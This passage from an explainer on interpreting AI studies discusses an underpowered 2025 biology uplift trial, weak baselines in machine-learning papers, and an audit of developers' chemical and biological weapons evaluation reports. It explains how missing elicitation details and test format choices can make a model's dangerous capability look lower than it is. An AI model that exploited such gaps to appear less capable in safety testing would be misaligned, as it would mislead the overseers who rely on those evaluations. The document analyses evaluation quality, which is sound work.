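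So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If AI had no effect, the chance of a null result was about 95%. By Bayes' rule, a null result multiplies the odds of no effect by only about 1.5 relative to a doubling (0.95 / 0.64) and about 3.5 relative to a tripling. The actual counts are slightly stronger evidence against a benefit, because the group with AI did a little worse.

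The trial's implications for later models depend on why people failed, and the records suggest several reasons. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, a weakness that better models may well overcome. About 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, so they may not have got as much help as it could give. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups also rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and a model that only writes better text may not replace watching someone do the work.

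Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, calls it a "mid-2025 snapshot" in a post for METR (2026). Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. GPT-5, the strongest model participants could use, came out on day 28 and scores 23 points below today's best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Righetti proposes repeating such trials about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million, which he considers comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks.

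The trial changed what people expected of later models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts. Before the results came out, the median forecast was that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would complete the core tasks. After seeing the results, respondents expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

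That is a large revision after a trial with so little power to detect a benefit. Part of it is reasonable, because beginners without AI succeeded only about half as often as forecasters had expected, which suggests the tasks are harder than the forecasters thought. But the trial gives much less reason to be confident that AI will add so little by 2030. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst risk from leading models.

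### Weak comparisons

Studies can also overstate AI, as in the research on fluid equations mentioned earlier. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) found that 76 of 82 articles (93%) claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and that 60 of those 76 (79%) relied on a weak comparison.

McGreivy and Hakim judged the comparisons between machine-learning and standard methods by two rules. First, the two methods must be equally accurate or take equal time. A standard method can run much faster when less accuracy is required, so comparing a rough machine-learning answer with a very precise standard one exaggerates the speedup. Second, the standard method must be an efficient one for the problem, since some are orders of magnitude slower than others.

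They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods, and in seven cases the standard method won. One machine-learning method went from 24 times faster than the standard method to ten times slower. Another was still faster, but by seven times instead of 1,000. The ten comparisons came mostly from well-known articles about fairly simple problems, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

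The review also contains unusually direct evidence of selective reporting. Among the 76 articles that claimed to outperform standard methods, 80% gave the comparison of speed or computation in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim compared these with 60 articles about a technique that researchers already knew to be slower than standard methods. Only 8% of those mentioned the comparison in the abstract, and 12% mentioned it anywhere. McGreivy and Hakim would like journals in the field to offer registered reports.

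These articles are about neural networks trained to solve equations, not language models, and the search ended in April 2023. The 79% therefore can't be used to estimate how often papers overstate today's AI. But any comparison can have the same two faults. OpenAI's launch table listed GPT-6 Astra's score with special software next to GPT-5.6 Sol's score without it, which breaks the spirit of the first rule. A paper that compares AI with tired volunteers instead of practising specialists breaks the second rule.

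### Missing details in developers' safety reports

Developers also publish research-style evaluations of whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A low score on these evaluations makes a model easier to release, so the incentive differs from that of a launch table. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three such reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped write. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

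Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Individual tests met a smaller share of the criteria. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met five of 19 applicable criteria, at least in part.

A test's format and the scores chosen for comparison can change how strong a model appears. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one correct choice, so a reader of its report would have seen no progress. When the test's makers later used a harder format, in which a model had to find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues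 added experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of these.

Without a full account of elicitation, a reader cannot treat a low score as an upper limit on capability. The reader also cannot tell whether one company's model is safer than another's or just had fewer attempts and worse tools. Developers may have good reason to keep some details secret, since explaining how to get dangerous answers could help an attacker. Reed and colleagues suggest that an independent party could see the details and confirm publicly that the testing was sound.

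The audit covers only three reports, which its researchers chose partly because they were among the most detailed at the time. Companies had not yet seen the standard, and reports have become more detailed since, so the exact counts are probably out of date.

### What to take from a study

*Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist for researchers. Readers can manage with six questions, which the next table applies to the biology trial.

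| What to find | Question | Answer for the biology trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which exact version did the researchers test? | Several leading models, which participants could choose between |
| Date | When did the tests take place? | 26 June to 22 August 2025 |
| Settings | What reasoning, tools, instructions and safeguards did the model have? | No safety classifiers, and beginners wrote the prompts after four hours of training |
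| Budget | How much time, computing and how many attempts were allowed? | 39 four-hour sessions, with unlimited attempts |
| Comparison | What was the alternative, and did it have the same conditions? | The internet without AI, with the same tasks and hours |
| Scope | Which people, tasks and models does the conclusion cover? | Beginners doing these laboratory tasks with mid-2025 models |

When a study reports that AI failed at a task, the most important detail is usually the model or the settings, because either could explain the failure. When a study claims that AI beats people or older methods, the most important detail is how the study compared them. A paper reporting that an unspecified version of ChatGPT failed at a task on an unspecified date gives almost no evidence about current models, but if that version succeeded, current models can very probably do the task too.
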